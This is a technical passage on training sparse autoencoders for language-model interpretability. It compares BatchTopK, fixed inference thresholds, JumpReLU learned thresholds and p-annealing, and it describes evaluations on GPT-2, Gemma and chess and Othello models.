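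BatchTopK lowers the total error but raises the error on weak inputs. Input B loses 39% of its squared strength, compared with 4% under TopK. This trade-off is reasonable if longer activation vectors contain more features, but a vector can also be long because a few features are strong, and then it takes up budget that other inputs could use better. Researchers can limit this by rescaling the inputs first. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026), which uses BatchTopK autoencoders to study the effects of adversarial training, scales every token's vector to the same length before encoding and undoes the scaling after decoding. If we similarly divide each row of the example by its length, calculated from only its positive values, BatchTopK leaves 3, 2 and 1 latents active instead of 4, 1 and 1.

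### Dependence on the rest of the batch

A drawback of sharing the budget is that an input's code depends on the other inputs in its batch. With k = 2 again, input B keeps latents 1 and 2 when it is alone in a batch, but only latent 1 when it is batched with A and C. In a batch with two copies of A, the six largest values all belong to the copies, so B has no active latents and the decoder returns only the bias b for it.

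This matters little during training. Batches are large and contain shuffled tokens from many texts, so the cutoff for keeping a value is nearly the same in every batch. An input may gain or lose a latent whose value is near the cutoff from one batch to the next, but this adds only a little noise.

Dependence on the rest of the batch matters more once the autoencoder is in use. Someone studying a single prompt needs latents that don't change when another prompt joins the batch. The tokens of one text are also a poor substitute for a shuffled batch, because they have so much in common. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik, 2026) found that after a latent activated in BatchTopK autoencoders and a related type, the model's activations on later tokens stayed more aligned with that latent's direction than usual. The alignment faded more slowly in natural documents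 than in texts spliced together from sentences of different documents. A batch made from one document would therefore contain many tokens with similar pre-activations competing for the budget, unlike the shuffled batches used in training.

### A fixed threshold for inference

Bussmann and colleagues remove the dependence by replacing the selection with a fixed threshold after training. For each of a number of batches, they take the smallest positive activation that survived the selection, and then average these values:

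θ = average over batches of (smallest positive activation kept in the batch)

In the example batch, the smallest surviving activation is 1.2. If two more batches gave 1.0 and 1.1, θ would be the average of the three, 1.1. From then on, a latent is active whenever its pre-activation reaches θ, whatever else is in the batch, so input B always keeps only latent 1.

The smallest value kept in a batch is stable enough to average. In the batch of 4,096 tokens above, it is the 131,072nd largest of 50 million values, so one odd input hardly changes it.

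The result is a JumpReLU with the same threshold for every latent. SAELens' *Training Sparse Autoencoders*, the guide to an open-source training library, explains that this is why the library saves BatchTopK autoencoders as JumpReLU autoencoders. L0 is no longer fixed. It should be close to k on data like the training data, but it can be much higher or lower on other data.

There are two common ways to obtain θ. The first is to average over fresh batches after training. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* does this with held-out data for six autoencoders with k = 32. The thresholds fall into two groups of three, at 0.783 to 0.787 and 0.741 to 0.743, so the estimate seems quite repeatable.

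The second is to keep a running estimate during training. Stevens, in *Training SAEs*, gives code that updates the threshold after every batch:

θ ← (1 − m)θ + m × (smallest positive activation kept in the batch)

Here m is a number between 0 and 1 that Stevens calls momentum. The method resembles batch normalisation, which also collects statistics from training batches and reuses them later. The Kempner Institute's *Batch TopK SAE*, a documentation page for the library Overcomplete, describes a similar running threshold with a default momentum of 0.9. That value may not transfer between programs, because momentum can mean either the weight of the newest batch or the weight of the previous estimate. In Stevens' code it is the weight of the newest batch, so 0.9 would make the estimate depend almost entirely on the last batch or two. Under the opposite convention, the estimate would average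 over about ten batches. The budget can also differ between programs. In Overcomplete, the number of activations to keep applies to the entire batch, so it corresponds to n × k. A user who enters 50, meaning 50 per token, would get 50 across all 4,096 tokens.

A running estimate of the threshold can be wrong in two ways. Stevens' version starts at zero and takes time to rise. If every batch has a smallest surviving activation of 1.2 and m is 0.1, the estimate is 0.12 after one batch, 0.78 after ten and 1.19 after fifty, so an evaluation early in training would count far too many latents as active. If the threshold is still exactly zero, the code uses a plain ReLU, which keeps every positive pre-activation. The estimate also lags behind the encoder, whose weights keep changing. This lag is harmless if the weights have nearly settled by the end of training, and averaging over fresh batches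 afterwards avoids it.

Drift in the data is harder to handle, because a threshold is an absolute number. If all pre-activations on a new kind of text were half as large as in the example, BatchTopK would select the same six latents, since halving does not change the ranking. A fixed threshold of 1.2 would keep only four of them: three on input A, one on input C and none on input B. If the pre-activations were 40% larger instead, the same threshold would keep seven. Scaling every token's activation vector to the same length guards against changes in overall size, but not against text that contains more or fewer of the features the autoencoder has learned. In that case a change in L0 may be what the researcher wants, since a fixed threshold lets richer text have more active latents. Measuring L0 again is still worthwhile before comparing autoencoders on new data.

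### Experiments on GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B

Bussmann and colleagues tested BatchTopK on layer 8 of GPT-2 Small and layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. They trained every autoencoder on 1 billion tokens of web text, with k set to 16, 32 or 64. The widths ranged from 3,072 to 24,576 on GPT-2 Small, and the width was always 16,384 on Gemma. They measured the normalised squared error and how much the language model's next-token cross-entropy loss rose when the reconstructions replaced the original activations.

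BatchTopK beat TopK on both models and at all three values of k. It also did better across different widths on GPT-2 Small with k fixed at 32, although the BatchTopK paper says this lead "largely" held.

Against JumpReLU the results depended on the model and the measure:

| Model | Squared error | Rise in cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | BatchTopK better at every k | BatchTopK better at every k |
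| Gemma 2 2B | BatchTopK better at every k | BatchTopK better at k = 16, JumpReLU better at 32 and 64 |

On Gemma, the autoencoder with the smaller error degraded the model's predictions more at two of the three settings. Its errors evidently fell more on directions the language model relies on.

With BatchTopK, the number of active latents per token ranged from one to more than 80. A peak at the low end of the distribution came from the token that marks the start of each text, which has little to represent because no text comes before it.

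Most of the improvement must come from differences among ordinary tokens, however, because the marker is too rare to explain it alone. The texts were at most 128 tokens long, so the marker makes up roughly one token in 128. At k = 32, using one latent on the marker instead of 32 frees 31 latents for the other 127 tokens, or about a quarter of a latent each.

These experiments covered one layer per model, and Bussmann and colleagues did not test whether people could interpret the latents. They expected BatchTopK latents to be about as interpretable as TopK latents because the two methods are so similar.

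### One multiplier for the batch

The advantage over TopK also has a neat mathematical description. Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Priors in Time*, write both rules as constrained optimisation problems. Training minimises the reconstruction error in both cases, but the constraints differ:

TopK: L0 of input i = k, for every i

BatchTopK: average L0 over the batch = k

The standard way to handle such constraints is with a Lagrange multiplier λ, which adds a penalty of λ to the objective for every active latent. λ is chosen so that the constraint holds. TopK needs a separate multiplier for each input because it constrains each one separately, while BatchTopK has a single constraint on the whole batch and needs only one.

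The example shows why a common price is better. When directions do not overlap, an active latent with value z removes z² of squared error, so it is worth keeping if z² is greater than λ. For k = 2, these are the prices that lead to each rule's selection:

| Input | Prices that give TopK's selection | Prices that give BatchTopK's selection |
|---|---|---|
| A | 6.25 to 9.00 | 0.81 to 1.44 |
| B | 0.09 to 0.81 | 0.81 to 1.44 |
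| C | 0.36 to 0.64 | 0.81 to 1.44 |

No single cutoff on error reduction reproduces TopK's choices on all three inputs. TopK drops a latent on input A that would reduce the error by 6.25, but keeps one on input B that reduces it by only 0.81. Keeping the latent on A instead of the one on B would lower the total error by 5.44. With BatchTopK, no such swap would lower the total error, because every latent it keeps removes more error than any latent it drops.

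The same description applies to JumpReLU, which trains with a penalty of λ for each active latent. The researcher chooses λ and the average L0 follows from it, whereas in BatchTopK the researcher chooses the average L0 and an implicit penalty follows. Replacing BatchTopK's selection with a fixed threshold after training fixes this penalty too. In the example, a threshold of 1.2 corresponds to a penalty of 1.44 per active latent.

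Lubana and colleagues also translate each rule into a prior, which describes the method's assumptions about the codes before any data is observed. Their formula for BatchTopK does not match its constraint exactly. The formula penalises the absolute difference between each input's L0 and k, which would pull every input's L0 toward k, but BatchTopK constrains only the average. The argument about the multipliers does not depend on that formula.

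Their main criticism is that neither rule accounts for a token's position in the text when setting the number of active latents. They estimated how many dimensions the activations occupy at each position in two language models, and found that the number rose steadily as the text went on. Unlike TopK, BatchTopK can adapt to this in practice, since a token with more strong pre-activations gets more latents at any position.

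### Learned thresholds in JumpReLU

After training, BatchTopK and JumpReLU autoencoders have the same form, except that JumpReLU has a separate threshold θᵢ for each latent and learns all of them by gradient descent. The loss in *Jumping Ahead* is

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ × L0

On any single input, this loss has no useful gradient for θᵢ, just as L0 has none. But over the whole dataset there are always some inputs whose pre-activation lies just above the threshold, and raising the threshold a little turns the latent off for those inputs. The average loss therefore does have a slope:

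slope with respect to θᵢ = (Gᵢ − λ) × pᵢ

Here pᵢ measures how densely the latent's pre-activations cluster around θᵢ, and Gᵢ is the average squared error that the latent removes on inputs right at the threshold. If Gᵢ is smaller than λ, these borderline activations add more to the loss than they remove, so training raises the threshold. The threshold settles where Gᵢ equals λ.

Training estimates this slope from one batch, using only the pre-activations within a narrow window of width ε (the bandwidth) around the threshold. The backward pass replaces the jump with a steep slope inside this window, a trick known as a straight-through estimator. Narrowing the window makes the estimate noisier because fewer pre-activations fall inside it, but widening it adds bias by including pre-activations too far from the threshold. In the original recipe, only the thresholds receive this artificial gradient.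 The sparsity penalty does not directly affect the other weights, so they are trained only to reduce reconstruction error, as in TopK.

*Jumping Ahead* sets ε to 0.001, a very narrow window for activation vectors scaled to a typical length of 1. If a latent is active on 1% of tokens, or about 41 in a batch of 4,096, and its pre-activations are spread evenly over a range of 0.1, one of them falls inside the window every two or three batches. In the discussion under *JumpReLU SAEs Early Access to Gemma 2 SAEs*, a developer of the method confirmed that at this batch size and bandwidth hardly any activations contribute to the estimate, even for the most frequently active latents. Training still seemed to work fine.

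Separate thresholds help when some latents are less reliable than others. For example, a latent might have a pre-activation of 1.2 when its feature is present on only half of such inputs. Activating the latent removes 1.44 of squared error when the feature is present and adds 1.44 when it is absent. The average gain is zero, so this latent needs a threshold above 1.2, even if 1.2 is right for the others. If instead directions do not overlap and pre-activations equal the true strengths, a latent at its threshold removes θᵢ² of the error. Every threshold then settles at √λ, and a single global threshold works just as well.

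Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, found signs of this problem in BatchTopK autoencoders for Gemma 2 2B. They measured how strongly the decoder directions aligned with ordinary activations, reasoning that a direction that mixes several features aligns with more activations. At an L0 of 750, most of the values clustered more tightly around zero than at an L0 of 200, which suggests cleaner latents, but a separate group of very high values also appeared. They suspect that the shared threshold was too low for some latents and too high for others. The pattern fits that explanation but doesn't prove it, since they did not test whether adjusting the thresholds of individual latents would make the pattern disappear.

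A BatchTopK encoder has one way to treat latents differently, which is to give them different encoder biases. If a latent's bias is lowered by 0.3, the input must match its pattern by 0.3 more to pass the global threshold. But this also lowers every activation of that latent by 0.3, which reintroduces shrinkage. *Jumping Ahead* makes the same point about ReLU autoencoders and presents the separate threshold as the solution.

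JumpReLU shares a practical drawback with the L1 penalty: λ sets L0 only indirectly. Bussmann and colleagues complain that the comparisons in *Jumping Ahead* ended up setting autoencoders with clearly different L0 side by side for this reason. *Jumping Ahead* also offers a remedy, which is to penalise the distance from a target:

penalty = λ × (L0 / target − 1)²

On Gemma 2 9B, autoencoders trained this way ended close to their targets, but the method can miss under less favourable conditions. *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports an experiment that adds random noise to the pre-activations during training, with a target L0 of 256. At the two highest noise levels, JumpReLU's L0 fell to 122 and 203, because noise pushed pre-activations below the thresholds faster than training could lower the thresholds. At another noise level, its L0 overshot the target by 30%. TopK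 and BatchTopK kept their L0 throughout. Few people train with so much noise, but the experiment shows that a learned threshold has to be updated through training as the encoder's pre-activations change, while selection by rank adjusts immediately.

### Was 1 billion tokens enough for JumpReLU?

Because so few activations update the thresholds, training them takes a lot of data, which raises a doubt about the comparison by Bussmann and colleagues. They trained every method on 1 billion tokens, whereas *Jumping Ahead* used 8 billion and checked that its autoencoders had converged. At 4,096 tokens per batch, that is about 244,000 training steps against nearly 2 million. According to the guide to SAELens, a library that Chanin co-wrote, the original recipe works best with 2 billion tokens or more. If L0 has not come down by the end of training, the guide suggests a wider window and perhaps a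 higher initial threshold.

In the comparison's favour, Bussmann and colleagues chose the penalties so that L0 would match k, so their JumpReLU autoencoders did become sparse. Their learning rate was also about four times higher than the one in *Jumping Ahead*, which may have made up for some of the missing steps. But L0 can match k on average while the individual thresholds are still far from their best values, and those thresholds are the only thing JumpReLU has that BatchTopK lacks. Bussmann and colleagues do not report results from training JumpReLU for longer.

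The comparison was fair for someone who can train on only 1 billion tokens, and BatchTopK was the safer of the two recipes under that limit. But as a test of whether a global threshold is as good as separate ones, it was probably biased against JumpReLU because the training was short. JumpReLU's lower cross-entropy on Gemma at k = 32 and 64 is therefore more impressive, and BatchTopK's lead on GPT-2 Small is less certain.

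Anthropic's interpretability team has since changed the recipe. Conerly, Cunningham and colleagues (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, keep the learned thresholds but alter most of what surrounds them:

- The artificial gradient reaches all the weights, so the encoder itself can learn to move borderline pre-activations to one side of the threshold.
- The window is much wider, with ε = 2. They scale activation vectors to a typical length of √d, which is 48 for a model with 2,304 dimensions such as Gemma 2 2B. On the scale of *Jumping Ahead* the window would be about 0.042, some forty times wider than the original.
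- The penalty on each latent is λ tanh(4fᵢ) when decoder directions have length 1. The function tanh rises steeply at first and then levels off at 1.
- A further small penalty acts on latents that are not active, to keep them from dying.
- The sparsity penalty grows from zero over the whole of training.

The tanh penalty is a compromise between L1 and a count of nonzero activations. The penalty is 0.38λ for an activation of 0.1, 0.96λ for 0.5 and 0.999λ for 1.0. Its slope at 1.0 is less than a hundredth of its slope at 0.1, so it pushes weak activations strongly toward zero but barely shrinks strong ones.

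Conerly and colleagues did not test most of these choices separately, and they ask readers to treat the note like preliminary results from a lab meeting. They also don't compare the new recipe with the original, so the note doesn't show which change matters most. The wider window and extra gradients seem most likely to reduce the data needed, because each batch then provides far more signal for training the thresholds. SAELens describes the new version as a bit easier to train, though it has more settings to choose.

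Chanin and Garriga-Alonso used this recipe to train JumpReLU autoencoders on the same layer of Gemma 2 2B that Bussmann and colleagues studied, again with 1 billion tokens. JumpReLU and BatchTopK behaved similarly at low L0, but JumpReLU did better at high L0 in a test of how well a few latents can classify text. On artificial data with an average of 11 active features, the new recipe kept L0 near 11 over a wide range of λ. This helps researchers find how many latents should be active, but it makes a particular L0 harder to reach than in BatchTopK, where they can set k directly.

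## p-annealing: a penalty that moves from L1 toward a count of active latents

TopK and BatchTopK avoid shrinkage by dropping the penalty on activations. P-annealing keeps a penalty but changes it during training, so that by the end it depends mostly on how many latents are active and only a little on how strongly they activate. The method comes from *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, by Karvonen, Wright and colleagues, who tested it on small language models trained on chess and Othello games.

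p-annealing changes only the training loss. The encoder, ReLU and decoder are the same as in the standard autoencoder, so the trained model has no selection step and no global threshold to estimate. An input's code also never depends on the other inputs in its batch.

### The penalty and its slope

The loss is

loss = reconstruction error + λ(f₁^p + f₂^p + … + f_M^p)

With p = 1 this is the L1 penalty. As p approaches 0, any positive activation raised to the power p approaches 1, while an activation of zero stays at zero, so the sum approaches L0. Compare a code with one activation of 4 and a code with four activations of 1:

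| p | One activation of 4 | Four activations of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.2 | 1.3 | 4 |
| Count of active latents | 1 | 4 |

The L1 penalty is the same for both codes, although one has four times as many active latents as the other. At p = 0.2, the penalty for the denser code is about three times as large as for the sparser one.

Gradient descent responds to the slope of the penalty, which for an active latent is

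λ × p × f^(p−1)

At p = 1 the slope is λ for every active latent. When p is below 1, the exponent p − 1 is negative, so the slope grows as the activation gets smaller. Compared with an activation of 4, an activation of 0.1 is pushed toward zero equally strongly when p = 1, 6.3 times as strongly when p = 0.5, and 19 times as strongly when p = 0.2. *Rectified LpJEPA* (2026), a paper on learning sparse representations, gives the same reason for preferring p below 1: the steep slope near zero favours exact zeros, and large components get a weaker penalty.

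The effect on shrinkage is easiest to see with the single latent from before, whose decoder direction is already correct. Training now minimises

(a − f)² + λf^p

where a is the true strength of the feature. For p below 1, the best activation is zero unless a exceeds

(2 − p) / (2(1 − p)) × (λ(1 − p))^(1/(2 − p))

With λ = 1 this threshold is 0.94 at p = 0.5 and 0.99 at p = 0.2. Above it, the best activation jumps straight to a value not far below a:

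| True strength | p = 1 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.2 | Count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.0 | 4.5 | 4.89 | 4.97 | 5.0 |
| 1.2 | 0.7 | 0.94 | 1.11 | 1.2 |
| 0.9 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first and last columns are the two extremes that Zhu and colleagues derived with the proximal operator. The L1 penalty gives a shifted ReLU, and a penalty on the count of active latents gives a JumpReLU. Lowering p moves the autoencoder from the shifted ReLU toward the JumpReLU. Some shrinkage remains at p = 0.2, mostly in weak activations.

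For the inputs A, B and C, a penalty with λ = 1 and p = 0.2 leaves six latents active, the same six that BatchTopK selects with k = 2. The total squared error is slightly higher, 2.01 compared with 1.99 for BatchTopK, because the penalty still shrinks the active latents a little.

### Why training does not start at a low p

The steep slope near zero can also turn off latents that should stay on. For the feature with strength 1.2, again with λ = 1 and p = 0.2, the best activation is 1.11. But if the latent's activation is below about 0.047, the penalty pushes it down more strongly than the reconstruction error pushes it up, and gradient descent takes it to zero. Under the L1 penalty, the same latent would reach 0.7 from any positive starting point.

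Early in training, the encoder has not yet learned which patterns to detect, so many latents are only weakly active on inputs that they could later represent well. A low p would tend to fix these early accidents in place. Karvonen, Wright and colleagues did see training get stuck in poor local optima in their first experiments with low p. They therefore start with the L1 penalty, which is convex and easier to train with, and change the loss only after training has reached a reasonable region. (The full training problem is not convex even at p = 1, because the encoder and decoder change together.)

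A moderately low p can work without annealing, though. Riggs and Brinkmann (2024), in *Improving SAE’s by Sqrt()-ing L1 & Removing Lowest Activating Features*, replaced each activation in the L1 penalty with its square root, which amounts to p = 0.5 throughout training. On Pythia-70M, a small open language model, combining this change with removing the weakest activations gave a lower error with fewer active latents. The advantage disappeared at an L0 of about 15, and taking a second square root (p = 0.25) gave worse results than taking one. The training library SAELens also lets users set a fixed exponent, such as 0.7, for standard autoencoders.

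### The precedent in compressed sensing

Compressed sensing is the problem of recovering a sparse vector from fewer measurements than it has entries. Researchers had long believed that penalties with p below 1 work better for this than the L1 penalty, if one could find the best solution among many local optima. Zheng, Maleki and colleagues (2015) examined this belief in *Does ℓp-minimization outperform ℓ1-minimization?*, along with p-continuation, the direct ancestor of p-annealing. P-continuation first solves the problem with p = 1, uses the solution as the starting point for a slightly lower p, and repeats until p reaches its target. The hope is that solutions for neighbouring values of p are close together, so that each can be reached from the previous one without getting stuck in a poor local optimum.

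Their results were mixed. Without noise in the measurements, the best solution for any p below 1 recovers the vector under much broader conditions than the best L1 solution. With a lot of noise, L1 does better than every p below 1. P-continuation itself only slightly extended the range of problems that their L1 algorithm could solve, and was useful mainly when noise was low and the vector had very few nonzero entries.

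These results do not transfer directly to autoencoders, because Zheng and colleagues assumed a known, random measurement matrix, whereas an autoencoder has to learn its decoder directions. Still, the part of an activation vector that no short sum of decoder directions can reproduce acts as noise, and there may be a lot of it. Gao and colleagues estimated an error floor of about 0.2 for GPT-4 at k = 32. So the theory gives some reason to try p-annealing, but not to expect a large gain on every model.

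P-annealing is also looser than p-continuation because it lowers p slightly at every training step, without first training the autoencoder to convergence at each value.

### The schedule

Karvonen, Wright and colleagues trained on 300 million tokens in batches of 8,192, which is about 36,600 steps. They kept p at 1 for the first 10,000 steps and then lowered it linearly to 0.2 at the end of training:

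p = 1 − 0.8 × (step − 10,000) / 26,600

| Step | p |
|---|---|
| 0 to 10,000 | 1.0 |
| 20,000 | 0.7 |
| 30,000 | 0.4 |
| 36,600 | 0.2 |

The autoencoder thus trains with the ordinary L1 penalty for a little over a quarter of the run. It never trains at a constant low p, because p reaches 0.2 only as the run ends.

The final value of p has to be above zero because at p = 0 the penalty is a count of active latents, which has no useful gradient. The gradient is still usable at p = 0.2, so p-annealing doesn't need an artificial gradient like the one JumpReLU thresholds require.

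The decoder directions still need a fixed length, because halving every activation and doubling every decoder direction would lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction. The penalty would fall by 13% at p = 0.2, compared with 50% at p = 1.

Like the L1 penalty, p-annealing controls L0 only indirectly. Karvonen, Wright and colleagues tried starting values of λ from 0.02 to 2.0 to get autoencoders with different L0. Each attempt to reach a particular L0 takes a full training run, because the penalty keeps changing until the last step.

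### Adjusting the coefficient

Changing p also changes the size of the penalty. Suppose the recent activations are 0.4 and 0.1. At p = 1 they add up to 0.5. At p = 0.2 they become 0.83 and 0.63, which add up to 1.46, nearly three times as much. With a constant λ, the penalty would be far stronger at the end of training than at the start.

Karvonen, Wright and colleagues found that this made things worse than training with a constant p from the beginning, because the penalty was much too weak in the early phase. Their solution is to rescale λ each time p changes:

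new λ = old λ × (sum of f^(old p)) / (sum of f^(new p))

Both sums run over all latents and all inputs in the most recent batches, which the training code keeps in a queue. On those batches, the new λ times the new sum equals the old λ times the old sum, so the total penalty stays the same when p changes.

The direction of the correction depends on whether activations are mostly below or above 1:

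| Recent activations | Sum at p = 1 | Sum at p = 0.2 | λ changes by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 and 0.1 | 0.50 | 1.46 | 0.34 |
| 4 and 2 | 6.00 | 2.47 | 2.43 |

Lowering p increases the penalty on activations between 0 and 1 and decreases it on activations above 1. Activation scale varies between models and changes when the inputs are rescaled, so a fixed schedule for λ that suits one model could adjust λ in the wrong direction on another. Computing the correction from recent activations avoids this.

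Each training step lowers p by about 0.00003, which lowers λ by roughly 0.004% for activations of 0.4 and 0.1. If the activations stayed the same, these corrections would multiply to exactly the factor of 0.34 in the table, because each step's new sum is the next step's old sum, so the intermediate sums cancel. In practice the activations change as the autoencoder learns, so the final λ depends on the course of training.

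The correction keeps the penalty's value constant, but its slope still changes. Lowering every activation by 1% reduces the L1 penalty by 1% but the penalty at p = 0.2 by only 0.2%, so the incentive to shrink all activations together falls to a fifth of what it was. In the example with activations of 0.4 and 0.1, if λ starts at 1, the slope falls from 1 to 0.14 for the larger activation and to 0.43 for the smaller. Only activations below about 0.035 are pushed down harder than under L1. Annealing therefore weakens the pressure on most active latents and concentrates it on those that are barely active.

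The f^p penalty and the tanh penalty that Conerly and colleagues use for JumpReLU autoencoders both push weak activations toward zero much harder than strong ones. But the slope of f^p grows without limit as f approaches zero, while the slope of tanh reaches a finite maximum there. Under a tanh penalty, a nearly inactive latent can therefore still recover if that would reduce the reconstruction error enough.

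### Measuring autoencoders with board games

Researchers have no complete list of a language model's features to check an autoencoder against. Karvonen, Wright and colleagues worked around this by using two small models that predict the next move in a game, one trained on 20 million randomly generated Othello games and the other on 16 million human chess games. The models' input is only a record of moves, but earlier work showed that linear probes, which are simple linear classifiers, can read the position of the pieces from the models' activations. The positions therefore provide a list of features that the models very likely represent.

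The chess list contains 768 properties such as "there is a white knight on f3", one for each combination of 64 squares and 12 kinds of piece. The Othello list contains 128, one for each combination of 64 squares and two disc colours. A second chess list covers tactical facts, such as whether a piece is pinned. The researchers trained more than 500 autoencoders for each game, with either 4,096 or 8,192 latents, on 512-dimensional activations after the sixth of eight layers.

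They introduced two scores:

- **Coverage** measures whether single latents match single properties. For each property, the test finds the latent that predicts it best and records its F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Coverage is the average over all properties. A latent counts as "on" when its activation exceeds some fraction of its maximum, and the test uses the fraction that gives the best result.
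- **Board reconstruction** measures whether the latents together reveal the position. On 1,000 games, the test finds every property that a latent predicts with at least 95% precision. On another 1,000 games, it declares a property present if any of its latents is on, and computes the F1 score of the resulting board.

The scores can differ a lot. Suppose a latent is active only when a white pawn is on e4 and a white knight is on f3, and 30% of positions with the knight on f3 also have the pawn on e4. As a detector of the knight, the latent has perfect precision but a recall of 0.3, so its F1 score is only 0.46. A few such latents, each for a different arrangement of pieces, could still reconstruct the board almost perfectly.

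The best scores for piece positions were:

| Score | Autoencoder, untrained game model | Autoencoder, trained game model | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess coverage | 0.11 | 0.48 | 0.98 |
| Chess reconstruction | 0.01 | 0.85 | 0.98 |
| Othello coverage | 0.27 | 0.52 | 0.99 |
| Othello reconstruction | 0.08 | 0.95 | 0.99 |

The autoencoders score low on game models with random weights, which indicates that they pick up something the trained game models learned. Linear probes score higher, but they are trained on the correct answers about the board, and the autoencoders are not.

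The Othello coverage score also looks worse than it is, because the highest possible score is 0.667, not 1. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) point out in *From States to Dynamics* that the evaluation code averages over 192 properties, of which 64 concern blank squares and always contribute zero.

Coverage scores for tactical properties need more careful interpretation. An autoencoder for the untrained chess model reached a coverage of 0.93 on whether the player to move still has a queen, nearly as high as the 0.96 for the trained model, so this can evidently be inferred largely from the move record alone. The best coverage for pins was only 0.33, but even the linear probe scored just 0.67, so the chess model may not represent pins as a direction.

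Both scores also detect differences that the usual measures do not. Autoencoders with 4,096 and 8,192 latents appeared equally good on loss recovered at a given L0, but the wider ones had better coverage and board reconstruction.

### Results for p-annealing

Karvonen, Wright and colleagues compared standard and Gated autoencoders, training each with a constant L1 penalty and with p-annealing. For standard autoencoders, p-annealing consistently beat the constant penalty on the usual measures and on coverage. Standard autoencoders trained with p-annealing had coverage comparable to that of Gated autoencoders trained without it. In some cases, including chess, the Gated autoencoders recovered more of the game model's predictive performance.

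A Gated autoencoder needs about 50% more computation per forward pass, so it is useful to match its coverage with the standard architecture. But the evidence that p-annealing does this is a set of scatter plots without a summary score for each method, and "comparable" is partly a judgement by eye. The comparison supports p-annealing as an improvement on the L1 penalty, but it leaves out TopK, so it does not show whether a penalty is better than selecting latents by rank. SAEBench later compared p-annealing with the TopK family on language models.

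To measure shrinkage, they asked how much one would have to rescale the reconstructions to fit the original activations best. They define γ as the number that minimises the average of

‖x̂/γ − x‖²

A γ of 1 means no overall bias, and a γ below 1 means the reconstructions are too small. P-annealing and Gated autoencoders improved γ by similar amounts over the standard L1 autoencoder. The values clustered around 0.98 in chess and 0.80 in Othello, and the researchers suspect that differences between the models or the data explain the gap. Since γ is a single factor for the whole reconstruction, it would not show whether weak activations still shrink more than strong ones, as the formula for a single latent predicts.

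### Combining p-annealing with Gated autoencoders

P-annealing changes only the penalty, so it can be added to any architecture that has one. In a Gated autoencoder, one set of encoder weights computes a gate score for each latent, and other weights determine how strongly the latent activates. A latent is active only if its gate score is positive, and the L1 penalty applies only to the positive gate scores.

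The gate that determines which latents activate is an on-off step with no useful gradient, so the main reconstruction error cannot train it. Rajamanoharan and colleagues therefore added a second reconstruction that uses the positive gate scores as activations. This reconstruction's error rises if the penalty lowers useful gate scores too far.

The combined method replaces the sum of positive gate scores with the sum of their pth powers and lowers p on the same schedule. This may help because annealing brings the sum closer to a count of active latents. The Gated design already protects the activations from the L1 penalty, but the choice of active latents still depends on a sum of scores used in place of that count. The best λ for the combination differs from the best λ for an ordinary Gated autoencoder, so it has to be tuned separately.

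A later experiment on Othello suggests that the combination is not always an improvement. Cao and colleagues tried to detect illegal moves from an Othello model's internal activations. They measured how far the activation vector moved from one turn to the next, and treated a shorter distance than usual for that point in a legal game as a sign of an illegal move. On the raw activations, this method ranked a random illegal move above a random legal one about 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

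They then measured the same distance between latent codes from eight kinds of autoencoder, including a standard one with p-annealing and Gated ones with and without it. Several of the eight beat the raw activations. The Gated autoencoder without p-annealing scored highest, at about 75%.

This narrow test used one autoencoder of each kind. Cao and colleagues chose them for an L0 near 219, but the values ranged from 184 to 260, and board reconstruction ranged from 0.46 to 0.94. An L0 of 219 is also high for activations with only 512 dimensions. The ranking could easily change for sparser codes, and an autoencoder that detects illegal moves well doesn't necessarily have the most interpretable latents.

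### A later combination on a language model

Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Aligned Training*, combined p-annealing with an encoder constraint that sets the dot product of each latent's encoder row and decoder direction to 1. They found that without this constraint, many latents have a dot product near zero, meaning the latent detects one pattern but reconstructs a nearly unrelated one. They argue that this problem is separate from shrinkage, so fixing one should not interfere with fixing the other.

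On Pythia-160M with 4,096 latents, the combination explained more of the variance than p-annealing alone at most levels of sparsity. P-annealing alone recovered slightly more of the loss, but only in the sparsest autoencoders. P-annealing alone left about 27% of latents dead, compared with almost none for the combination. These autoencoders trained on only 50 million tokens, a sixth of what Karvonen, Wright and colleagues used, so longer training might narrow the gap.

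### p-annealing outside autoencoders

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) uses the same schedule to split a language model's weights, instead of its activations, into simple parts. It writes each weight matrix as a sum of many rank-one matrices plus a small remainder. A separate network estimates how necessary each rank-one matrix is for each token, on a scale from 0 to 1. Training raises each estimate to the power p and penalises the sum of the results, so that the model needs as few of these matrices as possible for each token.

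Here p falls linearly from 2.0 to 0.4 over the entire run of 400,000 steps. Bushnaq and colleagues start so high because earlier work on a related method found training much easier at values like 2. A penalty with p = 2 mainly lowers large values and does little to produce zeros, because its slope is ten times as steep for an importance of 1 as for 0.1. The value of p reaches 1 only at step 250,000, and by the end the slope is about four times as steep for an importance of 0.1 as for 1.

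They also list a single constant coefficient for the penalty, with no correction like the one for autoencoders. A part with importance 1 contributes 1 to the penalty whatever p is, but a part with importance 0.1 contributes 0.01 at p = 2, 0.1 at p = 1 and 0.40 at p = 0.4. The penalty on the less important part therefore grows about fortyfold during training.

Karvonen, Wright and colleagues found a weak early penalty harmful, but it seems to work in this setting. The number of parts in use starts high and falls steadily, and the final decomposition of a model with 67 million parameters used on average 205 of about 10,000 live parts per token. The weak early penalty may work here because importances cannot exceed 1, which bounds the penalty, whereas an autoencoder's activations can have any scale. For a new model, Bushnaq and colleagues recommend keeping the same schedule and tuning the coefficient,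 to which the results are very sensitive. They do not report a run with a constant p, so it is unclear how much annealing itself contributes.

*Automatic Rank Allocation for Low-Rank Adaptation in Large Language Models* (2026) applies a penalty with p below 1 to fine-tuning. Low-rank adaptation trains small additions to a model's weight matrices instead of the matrices themselves, and someone has to decide how large each addition should be. The penalty can determine these sizes during training because it reduces small entries to exactly zero and keeps large ones.

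## Dead latents: why they appear and how they are revived

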